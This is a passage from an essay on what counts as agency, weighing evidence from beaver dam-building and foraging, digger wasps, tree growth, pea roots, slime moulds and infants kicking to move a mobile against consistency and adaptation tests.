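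He judged the sound by human ears, and a beaver may hear a trickle that a person can't. He also visited most sites only about twice a year, so he would have missed whatever happened just before a beaver laid its first branch. The noisy river is better evidence, because the supposed trigger was plainly present there and the beavers did not build. The beaver blog Martinez Beavers quotes Jordan Kennedy, who studies how beavers build, as saying that if the sound of running water were enough, beavers would be trying to dam Niagara. SICB's *Who's Dam Busy?* reports her finding that beavers wait to build until the flow has dropped far enough.

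### What the beavers changed when building failed

Richard watched captive beavers in a park near Paris. In February 1960 he shone a weak light into their lodge through a small hatch. The beavers built something like a small dam of branches and mud on the bank near the hatch, although there was no current or sound of water. He could still open the hatch. They then took the material from the dam and piled it upright against the hatch, as they would when building a lodge.

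Long afterwards, he tried lighting the lodge twice more. Each time the beavers cut the electric wires outside, though they had lived among many wires for ten years and almost never cut any. When he reconnected the light, they plastered the bulb with mud. At a sluice they could not climb or get round, beavers built a ramp three metres high and maintained it for several years.

Richard thought the first response to any difficulty was stereotyped. His beavers piled wood and mud around a puzzle box they could not open, and around the feet of a visitor who crouched quietly in their territory. Neither pile had an obvious use. Their later responses were more flexible, and they might extend the pile, move it or turn it into something else. Richard also corrected Wilsson's statement that a hole in the lodge wall always triggers building. Beavers leave the air hole at the top of the lodge open, and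 narrow it with sticks when it suits them, but a nursing mother will close a hole that an observer has just made.

Richard inferred from this that a beaver has something like a plan of work, but his observations do not establish that much. He had no comparison group, did not report how often the beavers' first attempts failed without being corrected, and admitted that another beaver might have reacted differently or not at all. Still, a rule of piling up material in response to sound would not explain why the beavers took apart a structure that had failed and reused its material where it worked.

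Not every difference between dams is an adjustment by the beaver, though. The nineteenth-century anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan recorded a series of seven dams in one gorge, and *The Beavers and the Bees* (Cheng, 2006) presents them as beavers adapting their design to the place. But a fixed rule, such as "add mud wherever water gets through", also produces a different dam in every stream, just as a thermostat runs the heater for longer in a cold house. Beavers seem to inherit the movements, the interest in wood and mud, and the readiness to pile. The site affects where and when they build. Correcting a failed attempt is the best evidence that the effects of the work matter to the individual beaver, but there are only anecdotes of beavers doing this.

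### Why distance should make a beaver choosier

Beavers fell trees for bark to eat and for wood to build with. Richard observed that they seldom go more than 30 or 40 metres from the water. In 1979 Gordon Orians and Nolan Pearson published a general model of animals that carry food back to a fixed base, which biologists call central-place foraging. The model assumes that the animal maximises the energy it brings home per minute. For a beaver that brings home one tree per trip,

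$$\text{rate} = \frac{E}{c + t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{back}}}$$

where E is the energy in the tree, c is the time it takes to cut, and the other two terms are the times spent walking out and back.

Suppose a small tree gives 100 units of energy and takes 3 minutes to cut, and a large one gives 300 units and takes 15 minutes. Close to the pond, where the round trip takes 2 minutes, the small tree gives 100/5 = 20 units a minute and the large one 300/17 = 17.6. Further away, where the round trip takes 12 minutes, the small tree gives 100/15 = 6.7 and the large one 300/27 = 11.1. The rates are equal when the round trip takes 3 minutes. The beaver should therefore accept small trees near the water and refuse them far from it.

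The example assumes that a beaver drags a large tree as fast as a small one. If the large tree instead makes the walk home take six times as long but needs only 6 minutes to cut, it gives 300/(6 + 1 + 6) = 23.1 units a minute near the pond, better than the small tree's 20. Far away it gives 300/(6 + 6 + 36) = 6.3, slightly worse than the small tree's 6.7. The beaver should still be choosier at a distance, but now it should insist on *small* trees.

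Field studies have found both patterns. Stephen Jenkins reported in 1980 that beavers in Massachusetts cut smaller trees further from the water, as the version of the model with slow hauling predicts and the first version does not. In 1985 Mark McGinley and Thomas Whitham reported that beavers feeding on cottonwoods favoured larger branches more strongly as distance increased. A 1988 study by Jenkins, John Basey and Peter Busher suggests that a site's history also matters. Beavers at a newly occupied pond preferred small aspens, while those at a pond where beavers had been cutting for more than 20 years avoided the smallest aspens and preferred large ones. Many of the small trees at the older site had grown back in a juvenile form, whose bark contained more of a chemical that may deter beavers.

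A model that can explain either result risks fitting any behaviour, as some utility functions do. A biologist can still test it by measuring how long cutting and dragging take before looking at which trees the beavers chose. If the measured times predict a preference for small trees and the beavers choose large ones, the model has failed, unless someone then adds another factor to make it fit. Danger from predators is a tempting addition because it also increases with distance and can account for much of what travel time does not.

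Stumps are also an imperfect record of what beavers like to eat. According to Richard, beavers eat only three or four kinds of tree but will build with almost any wood, so a survey that counts every stump mixes trees cut for food with trees cut for building. He also found that beavers avoid felling the trees next to their home, although these are the easiest to reach, and he thought they did this to keep the place hidden. That is a sensible reason, but it means the beaver's choices reflect more than energy per minute.

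### Different verdicts on the same beaver

Nobody seems to have given a beaver the full consistency test, although distance could stand in for price. An experimenter could set out bundles of aspen and willow at different distances, then swap their places and see whether the choices form a cycle. The experimenter would have to record the distances as well as the trees. In the first example above, the beaver chooses a small tree over a large one near the pond, but a large tree over a small one further away. These choices would seem contradictory to someone who recorded only the trees, but the beaver is maximising the same quantity both times.

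Like Becker's random shoppers, beavers would produce some of the expected pattern even if they did not weigh costs. A beaver that walks inland and fells whatever trees it meets first will leave most of its stumps near the water, so the decline in felling with distance is weak evidence of economic choice. The change in size preference with distance is stronger evidence, provided that the biologist compares the trees the beavers cut with those available at the same distance.

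Building over a loudspeaker may also be perfectly consistent, depending on the beaver's goal. It was the right response every time if the beaver wants to cover the sound of running water, but if it wants a deep pond, it wasted its effort on a dry wall. The consistency test can't be used to tell which goal the beaver has. A beaver that responded automatically to the sound would also score better on the test than Richard's beavers, which responded to the same light in several ways, by building, cutting wires and applying mud.

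The preference for different sizes at different distances does not pass the adaptation test on its own. Beavers can observe distance on each trip, so an inherited rule, "far away, take only small trees", would produce the same choices. The aspens are more promising evidence, because there the value of a small tree had changed. Even so, the beavers might have been following a rule they were born with, to reject bark that tasted bad. A test would have to make small trees unrewarding in a way that beavers could discover only by experience, and then check whether they changed their habits.

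In Wilsson's experiment, beavers piled mud on a speaker. On the usual account, this fails if the goal is deep water, because it had no effect on any pond. But the mud may have muffled the speaker. If it did, and the beavers wanted quiet, their work succeeded and they had no reason to stop. A fairer test would keep the sound equally loud however much they piled on it, and continue for weeks. If they kept building, the policy would count as adaptive only when considered together with the evolution that produced it. The same is true of a habit Richard observed in southern beavers that had been moved to Paris. In November they sank a store of branches for the winter, though they had never experienced a pond freezing over.

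The beavers that moved their failed dam to the hatch do better on the adaptation test, because they used the material differently after the first pile failed to keep the light out. If the anecdote is accurate, they responded to consequences within their own lifetimes. So a beaver can pass the test when it repairs a mistake and fail it when it covers a loudspeaker, even with the same sticks and movements. Foraging may pass the consistency test even if no one has shown that it passes the adaptation test. This would not be a problem for Dretske, for whom one kind of learned action is enough to make the beaver an agent. A definition that classifies the animal as a whole must specify which behaviour counts.

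The two behaviours are also connected. At five of the Polish sites, a dam seemed to give beavers safe access to new winter food. On one brook, beavers that had used up the food around their pond built another dam a few dozen metres downstream and fed around the new pool. In economic terms, the dam made the trees there a better option because they were safer to reach. The beavers might have built it in order to reach the trees, or they might have gone downstream to feed and then built because the water was too shallow for safety. Żurowski's observations fit both explanations.

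### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

Philosophers have often used digger wasps of the genus Sphex as an example of animals that only seem to act sensibly. The wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the nineteenth century, the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He repeated this about forty times, and she did the same each time. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine, and Dennett made the wasp famous in discussions of free will.

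Fred Keijzer re-examined the story in 2013 and found that writers had kept repeating a version the original evidence did not support. When Fabre tried the experiment on another colony, the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket straight in. In the 1890s the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham also saw a wasp abandon the routine after several repetitions. Nobody knows whether the wasp that kept inspecting would eventually have stopped too, because Fabre ended the experiment first.

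Some of these wasps therefore do change their behaviour when their cricket is repeatedly moved from the door while they inspect the burrow. Under a strict consistency test, the wasp that never changed would score higher. People retelling the wasp and loudspeaker stories turned "sometimes" into "always". Correcting the stories doesn't show that wasps or beavers understand what they are doing, but anyone who uses them to illustrate a complete lack of agency has to explain the individuals that stopped.

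### Whether the dam belongs to the beaver

Richard wrote that a beaver extends itself outside its body in its shelter, which he called an instrument for living in. Richard Dawkins made a related argument about genes in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is the set of traits its genes help to produce, such as the shape of its teeth, and Dawkins argued that it can include effects outside the body. If a gene makes beavers build slightly better dams, and better dams help beavers survive and breed, the gene spreads because of its effect on the dam, just as another gene might because of its effect on teeth. The dam, and even the lake behind it, can therefore count as part of the beaver's phenotype.

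This does not make the dam part of the agent. Dawkins was explaining which effects of genes natural selection can act on, and he also applied the idea to parasites that change how their hosts behave and to cuckoo chicks that get other birds to feed them. If an agent included everything in its extended phenotype, a reed warbler feeding a young cuckoo would be part of the cuckoo. That seems wrong, because the warbler has its own policy.

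That objection does not apply to a dam, which has no policy, and there is some reason to draw the system boundary around the beaver and its pond together. The lodge floor is only a few centimetres above the water, and Richard pointed out that a beaver resting beside the entrance hole can notice a drop in the level and so discover damage to a dam some way off. To predict when the beaver will go out to make repairs, an observer needs to include the pond. But a beaver that loses its dam can build another, while a broken dam goes unrepaired if the beaver is dead. The dam is part of how the beaver acts, much as a cane is part of how a blind man finds his way, but the animal still does the adapting.

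## Trees: growth that looks like optimisation

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get, given where its neighbours were, and as if it knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free position. For a tree in the northern hemisphere, this hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the south side than on the north, but less so on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the tree from the south. That fits what we see, although leaves can't deliberate and don't know any physics.

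Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. He was answering critics who complained that real businesses do not set output as the theory of the firm says, by working out the cost and revenue of one more unit and expanding until the two are equal. He replied that a firm can behave as if it maximised its expected returns, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved equations he has never seen.

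### Why the prediction does not show that leaves choose

Friedman thought leaves are denser where there is more sunlight because sunlight helps them develop and survive, not because they choose their positions. He preferred this explanation because it belonged to a more general theory that had passed more tests. The two explanations predict the same final arrangement of leaves but differ on how fast the leaves reach it. If someone built a wall on the south side of a mature tree, Friedman's imaginary leaves would move that afternoon, while the real foliage would take much longer to change. The as-if explanation correctly predicts the density of leaves, which is all he wanted from it.

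The hypothesis also leaves it unclear whether the leaf or the whole tree is the maximiser. Suppose a sunny spot receives 10 units of light, which the leaves there share, and a shady spot receives 4. If each of two leaves maximises its own light, both will end up in the sunny spot with 5 units each, since either would get only 4 by moving. The tree then collects 10 units, although it would collect 14 with one leaf in each spot. Friedman's hypothesis therefore describes competing leaves, and a tree that maximised its total light might look different. Evidence that closely fitted his hypothesis could even count against treating the whole tree as the agent.

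### Systems that get back on track

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when it is disturbed along the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

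$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

The first step moves the guess from 1 to 1.004, and later steps take it to 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 halfway through, the next step moves it down to 2.916 and the program still arrives at 1.414. A guess of −3 would lead to −1.414 instead, so the basin has an edge. Billiard balls in motion don't behave like this, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

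For the tree, Flint imagines a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The targets are the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow, and the basin includes every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. Stripping leaves or sawing off a branch changes the tree's final shape but not its tendency to grow to full size. Flint adds that the tree would grow a new trunk if someone cut it down. Many broadleaved trees do, and the aspens at the older beaver pond grew back, but most pines would die. The basin is therefore smaller for a pine, but the argument is the same.

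Flint nevertheless denies that a tree is a goal-directed agent. When a robot moves a vase, we can separate the robot doing the optimising from the vase being optimised, and a small change to the robot's memory could send the vase somewhere else. He finds no such division in a tree. Natural selection produced trees but does not drive the growth of an individual tree. The tree's DNA can't be the separate optimising part either, because every cell has a copy, and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. To make the tree grow differently shaped leaves, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

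A reader of the essay objected that the lack of a separate optimising part is not obviously relevant to whether a tree is an agent. The reader added that trees must keep track of their surroundings in some way, because they grow towards light and water and drop their leaves as winter approaches. The first point seems right, since Flint himself remarks that human minds are less centralised than we think, and we still count people as agents. But keeping track of the surroundings is too weak a condition to replace Flint's, since a thermostat does it too. When light reaches a stem from one side, the hormone auxin collects on the shaded side and the cells there lengthen, which bends the stem towards the light. This response uses information about the light, but the same stimulus could produce the same bend every time.

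Another reader worried that anyone can describe any system as optimising by calling wherever it ends up its target, just as they can find a utility function to fit any behaviour. Flint's definition handles this objection better than the bare economic one because it requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. A rock in a box stays wherever someone puts it, so its target set is as large as its basin and its degree of optimisation is zero. There is still no agreed way to measure this degree in general, and *Defining optimization*, a set of research notes, says that agent foundations has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley also meets his definition, and he conceded in the discussion that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

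### Whether it matters who did the computing

One commenter in another online discussion, drawing on Dennett, argued that it is right to think of a tree as an agent trying to soak up sun, whether the tree did the computing or evolution did it in advance. The commenter made an exception for consciousness and some kinds of self-reflection. The adaptation test gives the same result when we include the creation process, and both have the same problem, because the heart also qualifies as an agent.

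The view also has difficulty with prediction, which is Dennett's own standard. If evolution did all the computing, a tree will keep responding in the old way under conditions its ancestors never met, whereas a tree that computed for itself might cope. Many plants grow taller when they have neighbours. Leaves absorb red light and reflect much of the far-red light just beyond the visible range, so a plant with close neighbours receives relatively more far-red. Its light receptors respond to the shift and its stem lengthens, sometimes before anything shades it. A lamp that adds far-red light triggers the same growth in a plant with no neighbours, much as a loudspeaker triggered building in Wilsson's beavers. The extra height can weaken the stem and make the plant more vulnerable to drought. Someone who knew how the receptors work would expect the plant to grow taller under the lamp despite these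 risks and with no light to gain, but someone who knew only that it "wants light" would not.

### Pea roots and risk

Trees are too slow for most experiments, so botanists often use peas. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016) describes how Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh split the roots of each pea plant between two pots. In a preliminary experiment, the plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. The researchers then gave both pots the same average nutrient concentration, but held one constant and varied the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher. *Beyond average*, a conference abstract on an experiment of the same design, reports that plants low on energy grew 25 per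 cent more root in the variable pot, while plants with plenty of energy grew 58 per cent more in the constant one.

The researchers had predicted this reversal from theories of how people and animals should treat risk. Suppose the benefit of n units of nutrients is

$$B(n) = \frac{n^2}{n^2 + 25}$$

which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. With an average of 2 units, the constant pot is worth B(2), or 0.14. A variable pot that holds 0 units half the time and 4 units the other half is worth ½B(0) + ½B(4), or 0.20. With an average of 10 units, the constant pot is worth 0.80, and a variable pot that alternates between 0 and 20 is worth only 0.47. A plant that maximised expected benefit would therefore gamble when nutrients were scarce and play safe when they were plentiful.

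However, the plant might produce this pattern without weighing any risk. Suppose that B(n) is the rate at which a root grows when the soil around it holds n units, and that no part of the plant compares the pots or registers how much they vary. Over a season, the roots in the variable pot would grow 41 per cent more than those in the constant pot in poor conditions, and the roots in the constant pot would grow 70 per cent more in good ones. These figures come from an invented curve, but botanists could measure the real one by growing peas at a range of constant concentrations, and check whether it predicts the results with split roots. Kacelnik said that the researchers did not yet know how the plants sense variance, or whether their physiology is specifically adapted to risk, and he did not conclude that peas are intelligent in the way animals are.

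An earlier experiment is harder to explain by current nutrient concentration alone. Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, found that peas put more resources into roots whose patch was improving, even when other roots of the same plant were in richer patches. A root that grew faster whenever its nutrient supply was rising would behave this way. This rule makes sense if rising supplies tend to keep rising, but evolution could have built it in without the plant having to work that out.

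### A slime mould that changes its preferences

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a protist, one of a mixed group of mostly single-celled organisms, and not a plant. In its feeding stage it is one giant cell with millions of nuclei, and it creeps about in search of bacteria and fungi. It has no brain or nerves. Light damages it, and Beekman and Latty (2015) report in *Brainless but Multi-Headed* that food has to be five times as concentrated before the slime mould will feed on it in the light. It can therefore trade food against danger, as a foraging beaver does.

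Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, used this trade-off to test whether slime moulds choose consistently. They offered the slime moulds oatmeal of different strengths in light or in darkness. The slime moulds' preferences were transitive, but when the researchers added a third, worse option, the slime moulds chose one of the original two more often. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes this effect in starved slime moulds. The effect violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding an option should not change the preference between the existing ones. People, bees, birds and ants make this mistake too, but it does not require neurons, since slime moulds have none.

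Switching preference when a new option appears may not be a mistake. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who prefers salmon to steak, but switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, because a restaurant that serves them probably cooks steak well. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) makes a similar point about foraging. An animal's current options can indicate what food will be available soon, so an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nobody has shown that slime moulds switch for this reason. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* looks for the cause in how distributed systems decide. When one of the slime mould's veins touches food, more fluid flows through it and it thickens while other veins shrink, so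 a small early advantage can grow.

The slime mould and organisms with brains fail the economic test in the same way, so the test does not rank the slime mould lower. Success at choosing is also weak evidence of agency. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould research, notes that the organism could make most of its choices between foods, temperatures or light levels simply by moving towards or away from a stimulus.

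### The dispute over plant minds

In 1880, Charles and Francis Darwin compared the root tip to the brain of a lower animal, and *Plant cognition after Darwin* shows that scientists were already divided over such claims. The plant physiologist Anthony Trewavas revived the argument in the 2000s. He defined intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour during an individual's lifetime, by which a pea plant that shifts its root growth to a better pot shows some intelligence. The philosopher Paco Calvo has also defended plant cognition, and *Decision Making in Plants* argues that organisms without brains can combine information from several sources and select among responses. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, an article on a nineteenth-century philosopher who thought plants had souls, goes further and suggests that sentience may be enough for agency and intentionality, even without higher cognition.

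The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues replied in 2019 that plants neither have consciousness nor need it. They argued that consciousness requires a sufficiently complex brain, which only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) seem to have. Their argument counts against plant agency only if agents must be conscious, and none of the tests of agency so far requires that.

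*Plant emotion revisited* reports a later paper by the critics, in which Jon Mallatt and colleagues, including Taiz, answered that *all* organisms have evolved goal-directed behaviour and that unconscious processes can produce it, so adaptive responses do not prove consciousness. This is a good reply to anyone who infers consciousness from how roots behave, but it grants that roots pursue goals in some sense. Okasha separates two debates in which biologists have used the language of goals. The first, in the mid-twentieth century, was about the apparent goal-directedness of living things in general, and a tree that regrows its branches is an obvious example. The second is about whether non-human animals are capable of "goal-directed behaviour", which students of animal minds usually take to require some representation of the outcome. Regrowing a branch does not show that a tree represents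 the outcome.

Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, falls between the two camps. She rejects plant intelligence if it means conscious, representational or deliberate problem-solving, but accepts a minimal, unconscious kind of cognition. To qualify, a plant must integrate several signals according to context, select flexibly among possible responses, use information that outlasts the stimulus, and adjust as a whole organism in ways that can't be described as simple stimulus and response. She ties plant agency to self-maintenance rather than psychological intentions.

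An experiment on creeping cinquefoil, a low plant that spreads by runners, shows the limits of these criteria. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* lists the plant among organisms that show decision-like behaviour without neurons. In 2017 Michal Gruntman and colleagues simulated neighbours of different heights and densities. The plants grew tallest among short, dense neighbours, which they had a chance of outgrowing. Among tall, dense ones they grew thinner leaves that work better in shade, and among tall, sparse ones they tended to spread sideways. This looks like selection among alternatives that takes account of context, but a fixed list matching each of the three conditions to a response would produce the same growth. Meeting the second criterion in this way therefore does not show that the plant arrived at the responses by itself. On Dretske's account, it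 would also matter whether any of them came from learning.

### Telling flexible control from a fixed response

Memory is not enough to show that a plant learns. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* describes how a Venus flytrap closes only if something touches it twice within 20 seconds. The plant must retain a trace of the first touch, but its rule about two touches need never change. Rosciglione similarly argues that plants that flower only after a cold winter keep a record of the cold, which does not by itself amount to learning.

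The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when disturbed. Monica Gagliano and colleagues found that it gradually stopped folding them when the disturbance was repeatedly harmless, and that the change lasted. This is better evidence, because experience changed an individual plant's response. To show that the harmlessness mattered, and not just the repetition, an experimenter would have to disturb other plants the same number of times and damage a leaf after each disturbance. If those plants stopped folding their leaves just as quickly, the change would not depend on consequences.

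A slime mould can learn a rhythm that an experimenter chooses. Beekman and Latty describe how Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds three times to ten minutes of cold, dry air, at intervals of 30 to 90 minutes. The slime moulds later slowed down when the next spell was due, although none came. Evolution could not have set that timing in advance, though it may have supplied the physical process that records it, perhaps in the way fluid channels form inside the cell. But slowing down did not affect whether the air turned cold, so the slime moulds had learned the timing of an event, not the effects of their own behaviour.

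Another test is whether a plant can learn to use a signal that had no meaning for its ancestors. In 2016 Gagliano and colleagues reported that peas in a Y-shaped maze had learned to use the breeze from a fan to predict where light would appear. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and a fully blinded analysis, and reported in 2020 that he did not find the effect. Rosciglione notes calls in the recent literature for caution about claims of animal-like associative learning in plants. Research on other plant abilities has often not addressed whether they are flexible. *Asymmetrical distribution of supports affect pea plants movement and shape* found that climbing peas respond to how many supports stand on each side of them, but left the flexibility of this response to further studies.

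The preference for improving soil would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could repeatedly let the nutrients in one pot rise and then collapse, wasting the roots that had grown there, while a second group of peas got rises that lasted. Roots in the collapsing pot might grow less because they were starving, so the experimenter would then have to give both groups fresh pots and let the nutrients in one of them rise. A pea that had adapted to the consequences would grow fewer roots in the rising pot than the second group did, even before any collapse there. If it favoured that pot as strongly as the second group, the preference would look like a response fixed by selection.

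## Infants: agency before consistent preferences

A three-month-old baby can't say what she wants, and a minute later she may want something else. She still clearly acts, which is a problem for defining agency as consistent choice. Second graders who were tested for consistent choices often violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), but such a test is hard even to set up for a baby.

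Carolyn Rovee-Collier, the psychologist who did most to develop the experiments in which babies kick to move a mobile, suggested that a baby who controls the mobile can "shop" for the amount of stimulation she likes best, as Sen and Gredebäck report in *Making the World Behave* (2021). In this analogy, kicks are the price and the mobile's movement is the good. But a GARP test needs at least two goods and budget lines that cross. An experimenter could tie each leg to a different mobile and vary how far each one moves per kick, but a baby has no fixed budget of kicks. She gets tired or agitated, and the session ends when she cries.

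Time is another obstacle. Kagel and Battalio's rats had about two weeks on each budget. At that pace, the 11 budgets in the schoolchildren's packet would take about 22 weeks, and a three-month-old would be eight months old by the end. If her later choices contradicted her earlier ones, nobody could tell whether she was inconsistent or her preferences had changed as she developed. Psychologists can test babies faster by timing how long they look at things, but babies look longer both at what they like and at what surprises them.

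### Kicking to move a mobile

*The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (Kelso and Fuchs, 2016) describes the mobile experiment that Carolyn and David Rovee introduced in 1969. Each of 18 babies, aged 9 to 12 weeks, lay under a still mobile for three minutes and kicked about 10 times a minute. The experimenters then tied a silk cord from one ankle to the mobile, so that harder kicks shook it more. Within five minutes the babies were kicking 30 to 40 times a minute, about three times as often as a control group whose mobile moved regardless of what they did. After 15 minutes the experimenters removed the cord, and within about five more minutes the kicking had returned to its original rate.

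In 1978 Rovee-Collier and colleagues moved the connection from one leg to the other, and three-month-olds began to favour the newly connected leg. Later researchers found such effects harder to reproduce. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues note in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (2021) that the experiment seems to work less well in laboratories than in babies' homes. Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues conclude from the literature in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) that babies reliably single out the connected limb only from about five or six months.

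Most of these studies counted kicks but did not measure the mobile's movement. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) tracked both in 16 babies aged three to four months. They also added a phase in which an experimenter moved the mobile before the baby could move it.

| Phase | What moved the mobile | Foot movement (metres per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | About 9 (implied by the 34% drop that followed) |
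| Not yet connected | The experimenter | 6.07 |
| Connected, first minute | The baby's foot | 6.42 |
| Connected, most active minute | The baby's foot | 10.12 |
| Disconnected | Nothing | 10.30 |

The babies moved less when the mobile first started moving, which is odd if its movement is simply a reward. They tended to freeze when it turned and start again when it stopped. Sloan and colleagues interpret this as a way of exploring the connection between the babies' movements and the mobile's, since a baby who never paused could not rule out that something else was moving it. But the pauses would provide that information even if freezing were only a reflex, so the pattern does not show that babies pause in order to find out whether they are moving the mobile.

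The babies also differed widely in ways that don't show up in the averages. One boy nearly doubled his rate of movement about 95 seconds after the experimenters connected him to the mobile, as if he had suddenly discovered what he could do. One girl was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, written by members of the same team, mentions a baby who doubled her activity without any sign of discovering her effect on the mobile. A high kick count is therefore weak evidence that a baby has noticed the connection.

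### What disconnecting the mobile shows

Untying the cord changes the consequences of kicking. It changes a mechanism and not just one event, because no later kick will move the mobile either, and the baby can find this out by kicking. In 1969 the babies changed their policy in response, as the adaptation test requires. But a baby might also kick less after 20 minutes because she was tired or bored. Switching the connection to the other leg is a better test, since tiredness would not explain why she started to favour that leg.

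Passing the test does not require much inside the baby, though. Kelso and Fuchs reproduce the rise and fall in kicking with three equations, of which the most important is

$$\dot{\delta} = a y^2 - \kappa \delta$$

Here δ controls how fast the baby kicks, y is the mobile's displacement, a is how strongly its movement excites her, and κ is how quickly the excitement fades. Faster kicks shake the mobile more, which raises δ and speeds up the kicks further. When the cord comes off, y falls to zero, and with the chosen κ, δ drops below 1 per cent of its peak in five minutes.

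But the equation depends on how much the mobile moves, no matter who moves it. As written, it predicts that babies will also kick faster when an experimenter shakes the mobile. In the 2023 experiment, they slowed down. Kelso and Fuchs could reply that *a* is larger when a baby feels her own leg causing the movement. But then *a* has to represent her noticing the connection, which is a large part of what the model was meant to explain.

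A simpler program avoids this problem. Spisak and colleagues describe a "babybot" that Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and others built in 2018. It has four limbs and repeats whatever movement has just produced an effect. It never represents or predicts what a movement will do, yet it comes to move the connected limb most. A program like this would also switch legs if the connection moved, so it passes the adaptation test. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues concluded that an increase in kicking does not show that a baby has a sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who does something. Having this feeling is different from being an agent, since a baby might act long before she has it.

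The babybot doesn't produce an *extinction burst*, a brief surge of kicking just after the mobile stops responding. If babies do, they may have expected the mobile to move and be trying to get the effect back. *From movement to action* (van Pelt and Hunnius, 2020) recorded brain activity in babies aged 3 to 4.5 months. Some babies' brains responded to the missing effect in a way that usually marks a violated expectation, and those babies also had a stronger burst in the connected limb. The researchers concluded that the sense of agency is only starting to emerge at this age. The link is suggestive, but the babies who showed both responses might just have been more alert.

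Sloan and colleagues also interpret the high rate of movement after disconnection as babies expecting a response and trying to restore it. But babies could also move more at this point because a moving mobile makes them freeze and it has now stopped. Their rate after disconnection, 10.30 metres a minute, is not far above the rate of about 9 before the mobile had ever moved. Spisak and colleagues note that researchers do not consistently find this burst of movement.

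### Which goal the kicks serve

Suppose a baby really is trying to get the mobile going again. She might want to see it move, or she might just want to make anything happen. Disconnecting the mobile frustrates both goals. So does moving it at random, as experimenters do with control groups. Moving it at random is like giving a mouse cheese wherever it goes. It can show that babies kick partly because kicking has an effect, but not what they want from the effect.

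Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, propose an experiment that could separate the two. The mobile moves by itself and stops when the baby moves the connected limb. A baby who likes to see it move should keep that limb still, and their simulation of a simple reward learner does so. Their other simulated baby looks for effects of any kind, using the score

$$C(m \mid a) = W_2\big(p(m \mid a),\, p(m)\big)$$

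where p(m|a) is the distribution of the mobile's movement m after action a, and p(m) is its distribution overall. W₂ measures how far apart the two are by lining up their values from lowest to highest and taking the root-mean-square gap. Suppose a limb moves half the time, and the mobile's movement is 5 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. After a movement the value is always 5, while overall it is 0 half the time and 5 the other half, so the score is √(½ × 5²), or about 3.5. If moving the limb stops the mobile instead, the score is the same. A limb with no effect scores 0. This simulated baby therefore moves the connected limb more in both versions.

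Nobody seems to have tried the reversed mobile on real babies. Even if babies moved the connected limb more, they might just dislike the movement that makes them freeze. An experimenter would therefore need to check how they react to a still mobile and a moving one.

A baby may also have no lasting preference for any particular movement. The network that Spisak and colleagues built starts with random weights and tries to predict what the mobile will do. It keeps a table of how interesting each level of activity is for each limb. A surprising result raises the interest to 1, and a correct prediction lowers it by 0.1. In one example, the network favours a medium level of activity, but the result is unsurprising, so it switches to a slightly lower level. That result is surprising, and the network then favours the lower level. Anyone who recorded only its choices would see its preferences change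 within three steps.

The rule behind those choices stays the same throughout. At every step, training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of three errors, which measure how badly it predicts, how far it is from the most interesting activity and how far it strays from a resting level. The researchers stress that there are no rewards, but Xu and Triesch remark that designing such errors is much like designing rewards. An economist could therefore say that the network maximises something. But the definition would then depend on the consistency of a rule inside the system, rather than of choices that anyone can observe. Nobody knows what that rule is in a real baby, or whether there is one.

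### One-year-olds who expect an efficient path

Babies may nevertheless expect others to be rational. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds an animated circle approaching another circle by jumping over an obstacle, and repeated this until the babies lost interest, a method called habituation. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and measured how long the babies looked. They looked longer when the circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Babies who had first watched the circle jump with nothing in its way did not show this difference.

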